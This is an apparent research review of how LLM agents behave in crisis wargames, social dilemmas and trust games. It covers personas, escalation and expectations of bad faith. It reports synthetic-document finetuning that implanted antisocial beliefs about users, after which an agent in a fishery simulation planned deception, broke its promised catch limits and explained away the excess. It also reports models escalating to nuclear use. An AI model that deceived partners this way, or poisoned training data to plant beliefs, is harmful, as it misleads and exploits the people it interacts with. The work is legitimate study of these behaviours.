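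If players know when the game will end, a selfish player who reasons backward from the last period will attack in the first. Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game without learning anything about its partner. That change shows how strongly Sonnet responded to the structure of the game, but it is little evidence of how Sonnet views others.

Some of the increase with three agents arises simply because there are more agents that could attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacks half the time, independently of the others, at least one of two copies will attack in 75 per cent of games and at least one of three in 87.5 per cent. The actual figure with three was 95 per cent, or 19 of 20 games, where this calculation predicts 17 or 18. The number of agents alone can't explain Sonnet's rise from 0 to 30 per cent, so the third agent seems to have changed how Sonnet played.

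There were fewer wars when agents could send messages, but reassurance from those messages does not explain the fall. As Chupilkin describes the game, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so nobody had received a promise before making the first move. Yet 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period, down from 51 without messages, which accounts for the entire reduction. The agents may have expected more restraint from a partner they could talk to, or they may have been less willing to attack while also writing a public message. Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity, which could help to maintain peace, but peace nearly always lasted in the baseline too once a game got past its first period.

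### Fear and trust in the agents' reasoning

Each agent also explained its move privately. GPT-5 said it attacked in the first period because doing so ruled out the worst payoff, and called this the "maximin" choice. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It doesn't require estimating how likely the other agent is to attack, so an agent can reason this way without assuming bad faith. Sonnet chose to do nothing in order to signal cooperation and find out whether a mutually beneficial pattern was possible, so it treated the other agent's intentions as an open question.

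Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 50.8 per cent were mainly about the value of cooperating when the end of the game is unknown, and 27.9 per cent were about precaution or pre-emption. These figures overstate how trusting the agents were, because a peaceful game of ten periods yields 20 explanations and a war in the first period yields two. The 28 peaceful games would have supplied about 560 of the roughly 666 baseline explanations.

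The same arithmetic shows that fear didn't always lead to attack. About 186 explanations would be precautionary, but the games that ended in war produced only 106 explanations of any kind, so at least 80 of the precautionary ones must have come from games in which nobody attacked.

When a third agent was added, precautionary reasoning rose to 34.4 per cent and reasoning about cooperation fell to 41.1 per cent. Copies of Sonnet still cooperated in many of these games, but in the tenth period one described that round as a natural point for everyone to defect. When agents could send messages, the share of explanations about trust or signalling rose from 5.1 to 14.0 per cent. One GPT-5 agent proposed that any agent wanting to end the peace announce it a period in advance, which would allow an agent to attack without deceiving the others.

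Another GPT-5 agent replied to a cooperative proposal that attack was the dominant choice and that it was attacking now. This reply was hostile but honest. An agent would be acting in bad faith if it promised restraint while attacking, and Chupilkin doesn't report how often that happened. Only one agent attacked in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, so it would be worth checking whether those 27 attackers had promised restraint.

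### Where does the escalation come from?

Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The models may differ in their dispositions. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening each other's cities in a 16-turn game. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training on human feedback, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

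Disposition can't be the whole explanation. The average value of GPT-5.2's actions was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with deadlines. Payne takes this to mean that the model is restrained only up to a threshold, which the prospect of certain defeat can push it past. But the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Chupilkin's baseline is clearer evidence for disposition, since default agents with the same prompt went to war in between 0 and 95 per cent of games.

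In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute models' escalation to their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or tolerate defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model trained on this material might expect the same resolve from its rival, but Panda and Reddie make no claim about what models expect.

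This argument rests on experience, and Panda and Reddie don't test it. It also doesn't easily explain why models differ, because large developers presumably train on much of the same strategic literature. It gets some support from an observation by two of its critics that AI players running France in a set of Napoleonic wargames always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. A model that reproduces history this way might also reproduce Cold War strategy.

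Those critics, League and Dawson (2026), are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they suggest that the game's objectives cause the escalation. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a long-standing border dispute and let the AI players set their own agendas. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

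Payne's rules fit this explanation well. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to how much more severe it was, and a side with enough territory won the game. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or hasten national decline. Under those rules, a leader had reasons to escalate and none to make concessions, even if they believed everything the other side said.

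League and Dawson had only three cases with a few runs each, and they say these can't settle the question. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no assigned goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't name the models or say whether the players had profiles, so it isn't clear whether these were default agents.

The proposed experiment to find what causes escalation would run a single scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model. Players would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, and either set their own goals or receive them from the game. If escalation appeared mainly when the game supplied the goals, earlier studies would have been measuring the effects of their own rules more than the models' behavior. The experiment wouldn't vary the leaders' profiles, which would need a separate controlled test. It also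 wouldn't have each player predict the other's first move, which would help show whether a player was acting out of distrust or pursuing an assigned goal.

### Are models more suspicious than people in the same seat?

Payne's tournament had no human players, but two other studies compare models with people who played the same exercise. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 national security experts, in 2024 or earlier, to play in 21 teams. In the exercise, the teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated the discussions of similar teams. The simulated players had backgrounds based on the experts', so they weren't default agents.

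GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. On the first move, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon fire automatically, and GPT-4 was more likely to let it select targets. Both also favoured holding fire unless the other side fired first. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely than the experts to escalate on the first move, but found no clear pattern on the second.

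Before the second move, some teams learned that China wanted to escalate and others learned that it wanted to preserve the status quo. Both the experts and the models responded to this information, but the exercise didn't test what the models would have assumed about China's intentions without it.

Newer models appear less aggressive in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which compared six of them with students in four exercises, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The fall may be largely because the students had heard the first round's results before they chose again, while the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in one answer.

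The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation, and Solopova and colleagues found little adversarial reasoning. However, the most common category, about a third of the main arguments, includes deterrence and signals to adversaries as well as avoiding escalation, so it could include some wariness about rivals. Each model also played an experienced intelligence analyst and read profiles of the countries, so the study didn't test the models' default behaviour. The same model made the decisions for every country, so it never had to guess a rival's intentions.

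Neither study asked the players whether they expected the other side to keep its word. On the first move of the older exercise, the models were more willing than the experts to use force, but this could reflect a different view of what the situation required. Researchers could compare people and models directly by giving people the same briefings as Payne's models and asking them for the same credibility ratings and forecasts. The human answers would still be an imperfect guide to real leaders, because wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, as League and Dawson point out.

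## What changes when the persona is removed?

Most of the crisis simulations gave their players profiles, so they can't show how the same models would have played without profiles. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) ran one policy game with and without them. The four agents are an industrialist, who either pollutes or invests in clean production; a government, which regulates or does not; an environmental activist, who campaigns or saves resources; and a citizen, who buys green products or cheap ones. They choose once, without exchanging messages or seeing each other's choices.

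Each of the 53 scenarios pairs a short story with payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. In 41 of them, all four agents choosing the green option is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none would gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, which have stories about debt crises, trade embargoes and the like, the equilibrium is for all four to choose the harmful option, an outcome Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the Tragedy of the Commons.

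The experiment varied whether agents had a persona and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. The industrialist persona, for example, runs a manufacturing conglomerate and prefers profit, but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. The experiment used four small open models, and in each game a single model played all four roles. With five repetitions, this gave 205 games per condition in the green scenarios and 60 in the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of games that reached an equilibrium, first in the green scenarios and then in the harmful ones.

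| Condition | Qwen 32B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, payoffs hidden | 89.3 / 0 | 95.6 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Persona, payoffs shown | 74.6 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 | 90.2 / 0 | 99.5 / 0 |
| No persona, payoffs hidden | 96.1 / 0 | 95.6 / 6.7 | 98.0 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 |
| No persona, payoffs shown | 16.6 / 90.0 | 52.7 / 65.0 | 50.2 / 0 | 93.2 / 0 |

Agents with personas almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they could see that it would benefit them. Removing the personas made no difference by itself. Only the Qwen models reached the harmful equilibrium regularly, and only when they had no personas and could see the payoffs.

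The same combination worked badly in the green scenarios, where Qwen 32B fell to 16.6 per cent. It fell from 74.6 per cent when personas were removed with the payoffs visible, and from 96.1 per cent when the payoffs were revealed to agents without personas.

The 65 and 90 per cent figures for the harmful scenarios come from counting every equilibrium as a tragedy, which is correct only if those scenarios have no other kind of equilibrium. The paper's tables that count tragedies directly list none in any condition.

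A tragedy rate of zero also doesn't mean the agents behaved well, because a game counts as a tragedy only if all four choose the harmful option. If each did so independently 60 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent of games would end in tragedy, and an activist that always campaigned would keep the rate at zero whatever the others did. When agents had personas and could see the payoffs, no game in the harmful scenarios ended with all four choosing the harmful option or all four choosing green, so some agents in each game must have chosen the harmful option while others did not.

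### Does polluting require distrust?

The payoffs don't support reading these results as evidence that a model without a persona expects the worst of others. The table below rearranges the industrialist's payoffs in one of the harmful scenarios, a debt crisis, so that each row holds the other parties' choices fixed.

| Government | Activist | Citizen | Pollute | Clean | Gain from polluting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
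| No regulation | Silent | Cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 | 15.5 |
| No regulation | Silent | Green | 14.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| No regulation | Campaigns | Cheap | 13.5 | −0.5 | 14.0 |
| No regulation | Campaigns | Green | 12.5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Regulates | Silent | Cheap | 12.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Regulates | Silent | Green | 11.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Regulates | Campaigns | Cheap | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Regulates | Campaigns | Green | 9.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

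Polluting has the higher payoff in every row. If the industrialist thinks there is a probability p that all three others will choose green, and that otherwise none will, then polluting is worth 15 − 5.5p and clean production is worth −0.5 + 3.5p. Polluting is ahead by 15.5 − 9p, which is at least 6.5 for any p. Polluting is therefore no more a sign of distrust or bad faith than defecting is in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

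Agents can also infer much of what to expect from the stories in the harmful scenarios. In the trade embargo, carbon regulation has nothing to apply to and consumers can buy only polluting products, so an agent might forecast no regulation and no green purchases based on the story alone.

Expectations could matter more in the green scenarios. An equilibrium guarantees only that the green option is best for an agent if the other three also choose green. Suppose buying green gives a citizen 5 if the government regulates and 1 if it doesn't, while buying cheap always gives 3. The citizen should then buy green only if it thinks regulation is more likely than not. If some of the actual payoffs work this way, Qwen 32B's fall to 16.6 per cent might mean that its agents did not expect the others to choose green.

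It might equally mean that the model misread the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that these models may not be able to process a table of 16 outcomes. They attribute the fall to agents responding more strongly to explicit payoffs, but agents that read the payoffs correctly and expected the others to do the same could have stayed at the green equilibrium. Forecasts from each agent of the others' choices would have helped distinguish distrust from confusion, but the experiment didn't collect any.

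### What the agents wrote

Each agent briefly explained its choice, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted keywords in nine categories, including payoffs, roles, morality and strategy. None covers trust, lying or deception. The closest category, strategy, includes "defect" and "compete" but also "cooperation" and "coordinate", so its total doesn't show whether an agent was wary of the others.

Strategic words appeared 368 times in Qwen 32B's explanations when it had no personas and could see the payoffs, or about once in every three explanations. They appeared nowhere else. Manoranjan and Gaikwad see this as a sign that the model had moved from playing a role to reasoning about payoffs. But the prompt may have supplied the vocabulary, since it told these agents they were playing a "strategic game". Game-theoretic words such as "equilibrium" were also common in explanations by Llama and Mistral,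 which never reached the harmful equilibrium.

The published examples show no suspicion. In one, a Qwen 7B industrialist with a persona acknowledged that polluting was more profitable in the short term but chose clean production, citing corporate responsibility and possible future penalties. Another Qwen 7B industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs chose to pollute because there was no regulation and citizens wanted cheap goods. It treated the others' conduct as part of the circumstances and didn't accuse them of anything.

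A Llama agent playing an industrialist without a persona compared the best and average payoffs of its two options in a green scenario. It put the averages at 10.1 for clean production and −1.8 for polluting. A simple average weights every combination of the other parties' choices equally, so the agent decided without forming any expectation of how they would behave.

### What counts as no persona?

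When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the personas, they also changed the agents' instructions. They write that all agents kept their role labels and that those without personas were told only to act strategically. But the prompt in their appendix calls each agent "Player i", describes it as a player in a strategic game, and instructs it to choose according to the payoff information provided. The list of actions still reveals the role, because only an industrialist would be choosing whether to "maximize profit via lax pollution controls".

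According to the appendix, these agents were also told to reason about best responses and Nash equilibrium. Such reasoning assumes that every player does what is best for itself given what the others do. An agent that follows the instruction will therefore model the other parties as self-interested, whatever it would otherwise have expected of them. When the payoffs were hidden, the same prompt referred to payoff information that the agent didn't have, which may partly explain why removing the personas alone changed so little.

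The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing a persona from the effect of being told to play strategically. Manoranjan and Gaikwad may already have data that could help. They tested seven wordings of the personas. The one closest to a default agent with a role label reads only "You are the [role] agent in this game". Another keeps the full persona but adds that the agent's primary objective is to maximise its numerical payoff. The seven wordings produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average, and as many as five, but the paper doesn't report which wording led to which outcome.

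Other studies use different baselines. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, leaves the persona out of the prompt without replacing it. Without a persona, a history of conflict with an opponent raised the rate of retaliation by 12 percentage points for one of six models and changed it by 5 points or less for the other five. Affonso's sparse prompts also did not assign the model a character.

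In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), the default, benevolent and malicious prompts all begin with "You are a competitive game player." The benevolent prompt adds that the agent values honesty and other players' well-being, and the malicious one adds that it should win by any means necessary, lying if it has to.

The word "competitive" can produce behaviour that looks like distrust. In this stag hunt, players get 4 points each if both choose stag and 2 each if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player who wants to maximise its points should choose stag if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above two thirds.

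Now suppose the player takes "competitive" to mean that it should finish ahead of its partner. If the partner chooses stag, choosing hare puts the player 3 points ahead and choosing stag leaves it level. If the partner chooses hare, choosing hare leaves the player level and choosing stag puts it 3 points behind. Hare is therefore the better choice even if the player is certain that its partner will choose stag. A researcher who assumed that the player wanted points would conclude that it put the probability of its partner choosing stag below two thirds, and might report that the model distrusts strangers.

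The wording can also change what the agent believes. If a prompt describes an agent as a competitive player, the agent may reasonably infer that the other players were given the same description. This inference would have been correct in the games where all three players had the default prompt. An expectation of hard play would then come from the prompt, and would be weak evidence of what the model assumes when nobody has told it anything.

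Chang and colleagues asked their agents yes-or-no questions about their own traits before and after five rounds of play, but didn't measure what the agents expected of each other. Among players with the default prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's score for agreeableness fell by 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3.2's agreement that the end justifies the means rose by 19. Qwen2.5 72B became less Machiavellian, and gpt-oss-120b changed little on most of the anti-social traits. Every version of the prompt included the word "competitive", so we can't tell how much that word contributed to these changes.

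### How much can wording matter?

The layout of a prompt can have a larger effect than most persona studies report. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same strategic persona in different formats and had them play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0 per cent with a descriptive one. The largest difference between two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

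Interaction between the agents accounted for much of GPT-5.2's shift. Against fixed programs, the same format change moved its cooperation by only 27 points on average. When two agents play each other, a slightly less cooperative opening can lead to retaliation, which lowers cooperation further. The low rate in a ten-round game therefore doesn't mean the descriptive format made the model expect much worse of its partner at the start.

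Wording sometimes matters less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a public goods game as a community project in which "community members" made "investments". A Llama model's average contribution barely changed, from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens out of 20. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more but still tended to free ride. However, the new wording had only one run, compared with five for the original.

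Personas do not always push behaviour in the direction they describe. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared cooperative and selfish personas while multiplying the payoffs by different amounts. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one at every scale. Gemini and Claude did so only when the payoffs were small fractions of a point. A drop in cooperation after a persona is removed is poor evidence of distrust, just as higher cooperation under a selfish persona is poor evidence of greater trust.

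### Split or steal

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), four open models each played 20 Portuguese characters at two settings of randomness, for a total of 160 sessions of 15 rounds. In each round, the agent and its partner each spoke once, which gave them a chance to mislead each other, and then chose to split or steal. The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

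Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds. In fewer than 11 per cent, one player exploited the other by stealing while the other split, so both must have stolen in roughly 15 per cent or more. Several characters were written to have low expectations of others. Rui, a mechanic, has been cheated in business and distrusts smooth talkers, while Tomás thinks people are nice only when they want something. Their group stole more often than the trusting characters, but still mostly split. The two characters classed as analytical, one detached and one fond of risk, exploited their partners most.

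The study has no real baseline because every agent had a persona. The only player without one was the partner, which was always GPT-4.1 mini, a different model from the agents. Its prompt called it a "Virtual Partner", a friendlier label than "competitive game player". It rarely exploited the agents, but we don't know whether it would have exploited them more often under another label, or how the four open models would have played without personas.

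Leon and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic and mood, and found more talk of friendship before splits and more talk of money and vengeance before steals. They didn't report how often a player promised to split and then stole, which would have measured bad faith directly. Comparing that rate with the other player's stated expectations would have shown whether suspicion was justified.

### Haggling over a price

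*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) did include a control condition with no assigned personality. In 1,737 negotiations, six models from 2024 bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 units to make and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. Each side had either one of six personas or the control condition.

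| Persona | Average price as seller | Seller's wins | Average price as buyer | Buyer's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 65% | 46.4 | 63% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 64% | 47.0 | 62% |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 51% | 49.0 | 55% |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 44% | 46.7 | 61% |
| None (control) | 47.5 | 33% | 51.0 | 48% |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 16% | 52.4 | 42% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 15% | 52.3 | 44% |

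In both roles, agents without a persona got prices closer to those of cooperative agents than to those of competitive ones. This counts against the idea that models bargain aggressively unless given a kinder persona. It doesn't show that the agents trusted the other side, because an agent might also accept a poor price to avoid losing the deal or because it bargained badly. The paper doesn't give the wording of the control prompt, which may itself have affected the results.

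The cunning persona, which could mislead the other side, did no better than the competitive one, which only pushed hard. In one published negotiation, a seller instructed to exaggerate its neediness faced a buyer with a competitive persona. The buyer at first noted privately that the seller's emotional appeal looked like a tactic. By the end it had decided that the seller's distress reflected its true limit, and it paid 50 for an item that had cost 40 to make. Jeon and colleagues don't report how often buyers without a persona noticed such tactics.

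Personas may have less effect in a complex game. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) had models set priorities for 50 characters in a game of conquest similar to Risk. When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, how strategic a character sounded barely correlated with how well it played (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). The correlation rose to 0.49 and 0.40 when the model instead answered a questionnaire in character and a program converted its answers into priorities. Every player had a persona, so this study can't show what removing one would do.

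### Has anyone tested for bad faith directly?

No published study seems to have tested whether agents without personas in a policy simulation describe the other parties as acting in bad faith. Chupilkin's security game comes closest, but its setting is abstract. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game has a policy setting, but they didn't look for accusations of deceit.

As a first attempt, a researcher could count how often agents wrote in their explanations that another party would deceive or exploit them, and compare the games with and without personas. The game gave nobody the chance to lie, so a better test would let each party announce its choice in advance and ask the others whether they believed the announcement. It would also need a baseline prompt that names the role but doesn't mention strategy, competition or equilibrium.

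## What shifts a model's expectation of others?

Removing a persona can change how a model plays without showing whether it expects anything different from the other players. Researchers can test this more directly by using training to teach a model something about other people and then seeing whether it treats them differently. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with beliefs about the people who use AI assistants. They chose these beliefs because AI companies publish reports on how people use and misuse their products, and later models may well train on those reports.

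They used synthetic-document finetuning, which further trains a model on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true, to implant that claim as a belief. They began with 1,625 scenarios, each combining a type of user with a task, drawn from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model then wrote documents in sets of four, with the same setting and task but a different motive in each.

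In one set, a brand strategist asks an assistant to analyse how competitors position themselves. In the prosocial version, the strategist wants to help a struggling cooperative of artisans get fair prices. In the self-advancing version, the strategist wants a promotion, and in the task-focused version, only to finish the analysis. In the antisocial version, the strategist is looking for psychological weaknesses in a competitor's clients, to manipulate them into breaking their contracts. Each document presents its motive as the one most users have.

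Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the four collections. Each collection had 12,358 documents and about 11 million words. They repeated the training three times for each collection, and they mostly compare the prosocial and antisocial models. The self-advancing collection is a useful control because it describes people who openly pursue their own interests without exploiting anyone.

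### Did the models believe what they read?

When the researchers asked what most users want, the antisocial models agreed in 97.8 per cent of answers that users mainly seek to exploit others, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. In another test, the researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed depending on the text used to finetune them.

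A model might repeat a claim without treating it as true, so the researchers also used a truth probe. They fitted it to the original model's activations on true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it to the finetuned models. In each model, claims from its own finetuning documents scored as more true than claims from the other three collections. When the researchers negated the claims, the model's own claims scored as less true and the others as more true. A probe that only detected familiar wording would probably not have shown this reversal, because the negated claims kept most of the same words.

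The effect extended beyond AI users. The antisocial models reported less trust in people in general than the other finetuned models did. On a questionnaire, they also rated the world as less good and less safe than the original model did, while the prosocial models rated it as better and safer.

### Suspicion of ordinary requests

The clearest change in motive attribution came from a test with 300 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The antisocial models attributed negative intent to 78 per cent of the benign requests and 99 per cent of the ambiguous ones. No other model did so for more than 2 per cent of the benign requests or 23 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

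The models also described people who were asking for advice. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described the user as feeling unappreciated and wanting to restore some balance to the marriage. An antisocial model described the user as denying the husband a saving to punish him for his failures. The antisocial models' descriptions contained words about manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others for 36 per cent of the advice requests, compared with 8 per cent or less for the other models.

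Despite this suspicion, the antisocial models helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.03 on a scale where 1 means direct help and 0 means refusal. They helped slightly less with benign requests, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.87. The training therefore changed more than their expectations, since a model that merely expected bad faith from users would have had more reason to refuse malicious requests.

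### What the trust games show

In the trust game, the model chose how much of its $10 to send. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. That amount would be tripled to $30, so the model would break even if it got $10 back.

With no record of the other party's conduct, the prosocial models expected more back than the antisocial models did, whether the other party was a person, an AI-assistant user or an AI agent. They also sent more, especially to people and AI-assistant users. But both kinds of model sent more to strangers than the original model, which had read none of the documents. In one set of results, the prosocial models sent an average of $5.5, the antisocial models $4.1 and the original $3.5. So the antisocial models sent people more money than the original did, even though they reported little trust in them.

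In other versions, the models saw a record of the other party's exchanges with earlier senders. The researchers also replaced the person's decision with a random device that had the same record, though the money it didn't return still went to another participant. The table shows the average amount sent after ten past exchanges.

| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
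|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.19 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the antisocial models' distrust is directed at people, and at AI users in particular. The gap between $0.08 and $7.19 rules out a general reluctance to part with money, but it is less clear that different expectations explain the gap. If past returns predict future ones, sending money loses money in both cases, so a sender trying only to earn money would send nothing to the device either. The antisocial models may have expected that a random device's poor returns would not continue. Or they may have sent money to benefit a participant who had done nothing wrong, but withheld it from one who had exploited others.

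The forecasts for AI-assistant users with a generous record raise a similar problem. Prosocial and antisocial models expected almost the same return, $14.9 and $15.2 respectively. Both figures are well above the break-even point, so a sender trying to make the most money would have sent all $10 on either forecast. The antisocial models sent $3.7, and a lower forecast can't explain their lower transfer. The prosocial models also gave more to AI-assistant users in a version where the recipient couldn't send anything back, although the antisocial models' gifts varied a lot between training runs. The training seems to have changed how much the models wanted to give as well as what they expected to receive.

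### One antisocial agent in a fishery

The researchers then put the models in GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so the group can fish for the full 12 months.

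Groups of five copies of the original model reached the twelfth month in all five runs. When an antisocial agent replaced one of the copies, none of the 15 groups reached it, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. When a prosocial agent replaced one instead, 14 of 15 groups reached it. In the first month, the antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons while each of the others took 10. That leaves 36.7 of the initial 100 tons, which double to only 73.4.

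In every run, the antisocial agent's private notes for the first month contained a plan to mislead the others. After promising a limit, it exceeded that limit in 82 per cent of the following months. In one run, it decided to take 12 tons instead of the agreed 10 because the excess could be "easily explained away", then told the others it hadn't meant to upset the balance.

This is bad faith by the agent itself, which is different from expecting bad faith in others. An agent that feared overfishing might take a large catch before the others could, but it wouldn't need to plan excuses. The antisocial models also scored highest on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They may have learned from the documents how people behave and then behaved that way themselves. The fishery shows that descriptions of users can affect cooperation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the good-faith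 prior.

Training on a favourable account of people did not guarantee cooperation either. Only 6 of 15 groups made up only of prosocial agents reached the twelfth month, a worse result than the original model's. Some finetuned models wrote text in the style of their training documents instead of giving a valid answer. The researchers gave all the fishery models a little extra training to reduce this problem, but some failures remained and may have contributed to the collapses.

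### What a second model replicated

Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model, and its stated beliefs moved just as strongly. The prosocial version sent an unfamiliar person $3.4, the original $2.3 and the antisocial version $1.1. Yet the prosocial version expected slightly less back than the antisocial version, $12.6 compared with $13.2, whereas one would expect the reverse if trust explained the transfers.

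The antisocial OLMo model also sent more to a random device ($3.5) than to a person with the same exploitative record ($1.5), but the difference was smaller. The prosocial version sent the device $6.5, so the reversal in the table did not recur. In the fishery, no group with one antisocial agent reached the twelfth month, while 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent did. All 15 fully prosocial groups collapsed, and even the original OLMo model sustained the fishery in only three of five runs.

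The findings on stated beliefs and on the damage done by a single antisocial agent therefore replicated better than the link between forecasts and transfers, which was weak in both models. That link matters most for understanding what models expect.

### How much text does it take?

Few real collections of text would describe nearly every AI user as an exploiter, so the researchers tested smaller amounts by mixing antisocial documents into ordinary web text. When these documents made up 1 per cent of the training tokens (the units of text a model processes), the models endorsed the antisocial claims 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent after training on web text alone. The published token counts imply that this 1 per cent was only about 120 documents, each used roughly three times in training.

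Behaviour changed less regularly. The models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 on average when 1 per cent of the documents were antisocial and $3.51 when all of them were. In a second series, with a rewritten antisocial collection, beliefs moved just as far at 1 per cent, but the models sent $5.41.

The result shows that a small share of documents can shift a belief during a short burst of extra training at the end. It doesn't show what would happen if the documents made up 1 per cent of a full pre-training collection. The model would then also learn from a vast amount of other writing about people, and developers would train it further afterwards.

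### Other explanations for the change

The antisocial documents describe assistants being used for harm, so the models might have learned to behave like harmful assistants without learning anything about people. To test this, the rewritten collection left out most descriptions of how assistants behave. Models trained on it still endorsed the antisocial claims, reported little trust and emptied the lake. But they gave a person $9.39 when the person could give nothing back, while the first antisocial models gave $3.02, so some of the original stinginess depended on details of the documents.

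In another control, the researchers trained models on stories about misaligned AI. These models endorsed the antisocial claims about users only 7.8 per cent of the time, and their private notes contained no plans to mislead. When only one model in a fishery group had this training, 5 of 15 groups reached the twelfth month. However, the trained models expected only $7.52 back from a stranger, below the break-even point, while the original model expected $11.30. Training on stories about untrustworthy AI can apparently lower a model's expectations of strangers without changing what it says about AI users.

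A gloomy tone, by contrast, made models less willing to send money but no more suspicious. Models trained on stories of frosts, illnesses and other misfortunes that were nobody's fault sent $2.5, less than the original model's $3.5, but they expected about the same return and rarely described users as manipulative. Their low transfers would therefore have been misleading evidence of distrust.

Finally, the training might have pushed the models out of their usual Assistant character. All four versions drifted from it, and the antisocial models drifted furthest. When the researchers limited this drift by adjusting the models' activations as they ran, the prosocial models' transfers fell from $5.78 to $5.55 and the antisocial models' fell from $4.01 to $3.29. The gap therefore widened, while the models' beliefs stayed the same. Changing activations associated with negative emotions had little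 effect on the gap unless the changes were far larger than the differences training had produced. These tests make it unlikely that drift or emotion alone explains the results, though they cover only the activation directions the researchers measured. Wu and Shi also steered a model's representations of motives, which changed its ratings but did not reproduce the whole human pattern.

### A record of past conduct

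Most users of a model can't retrain it, but they can give it evidence about the other party. In a single trust game, a record of the other party's past behavior changes what the sender should expect but not the sender's payoffs. Without a record, the antisocial Qwen models expected less than the original model's return of about $11. With a record of ten generous exchanges, they expected about $15 from an AI-assistant user.

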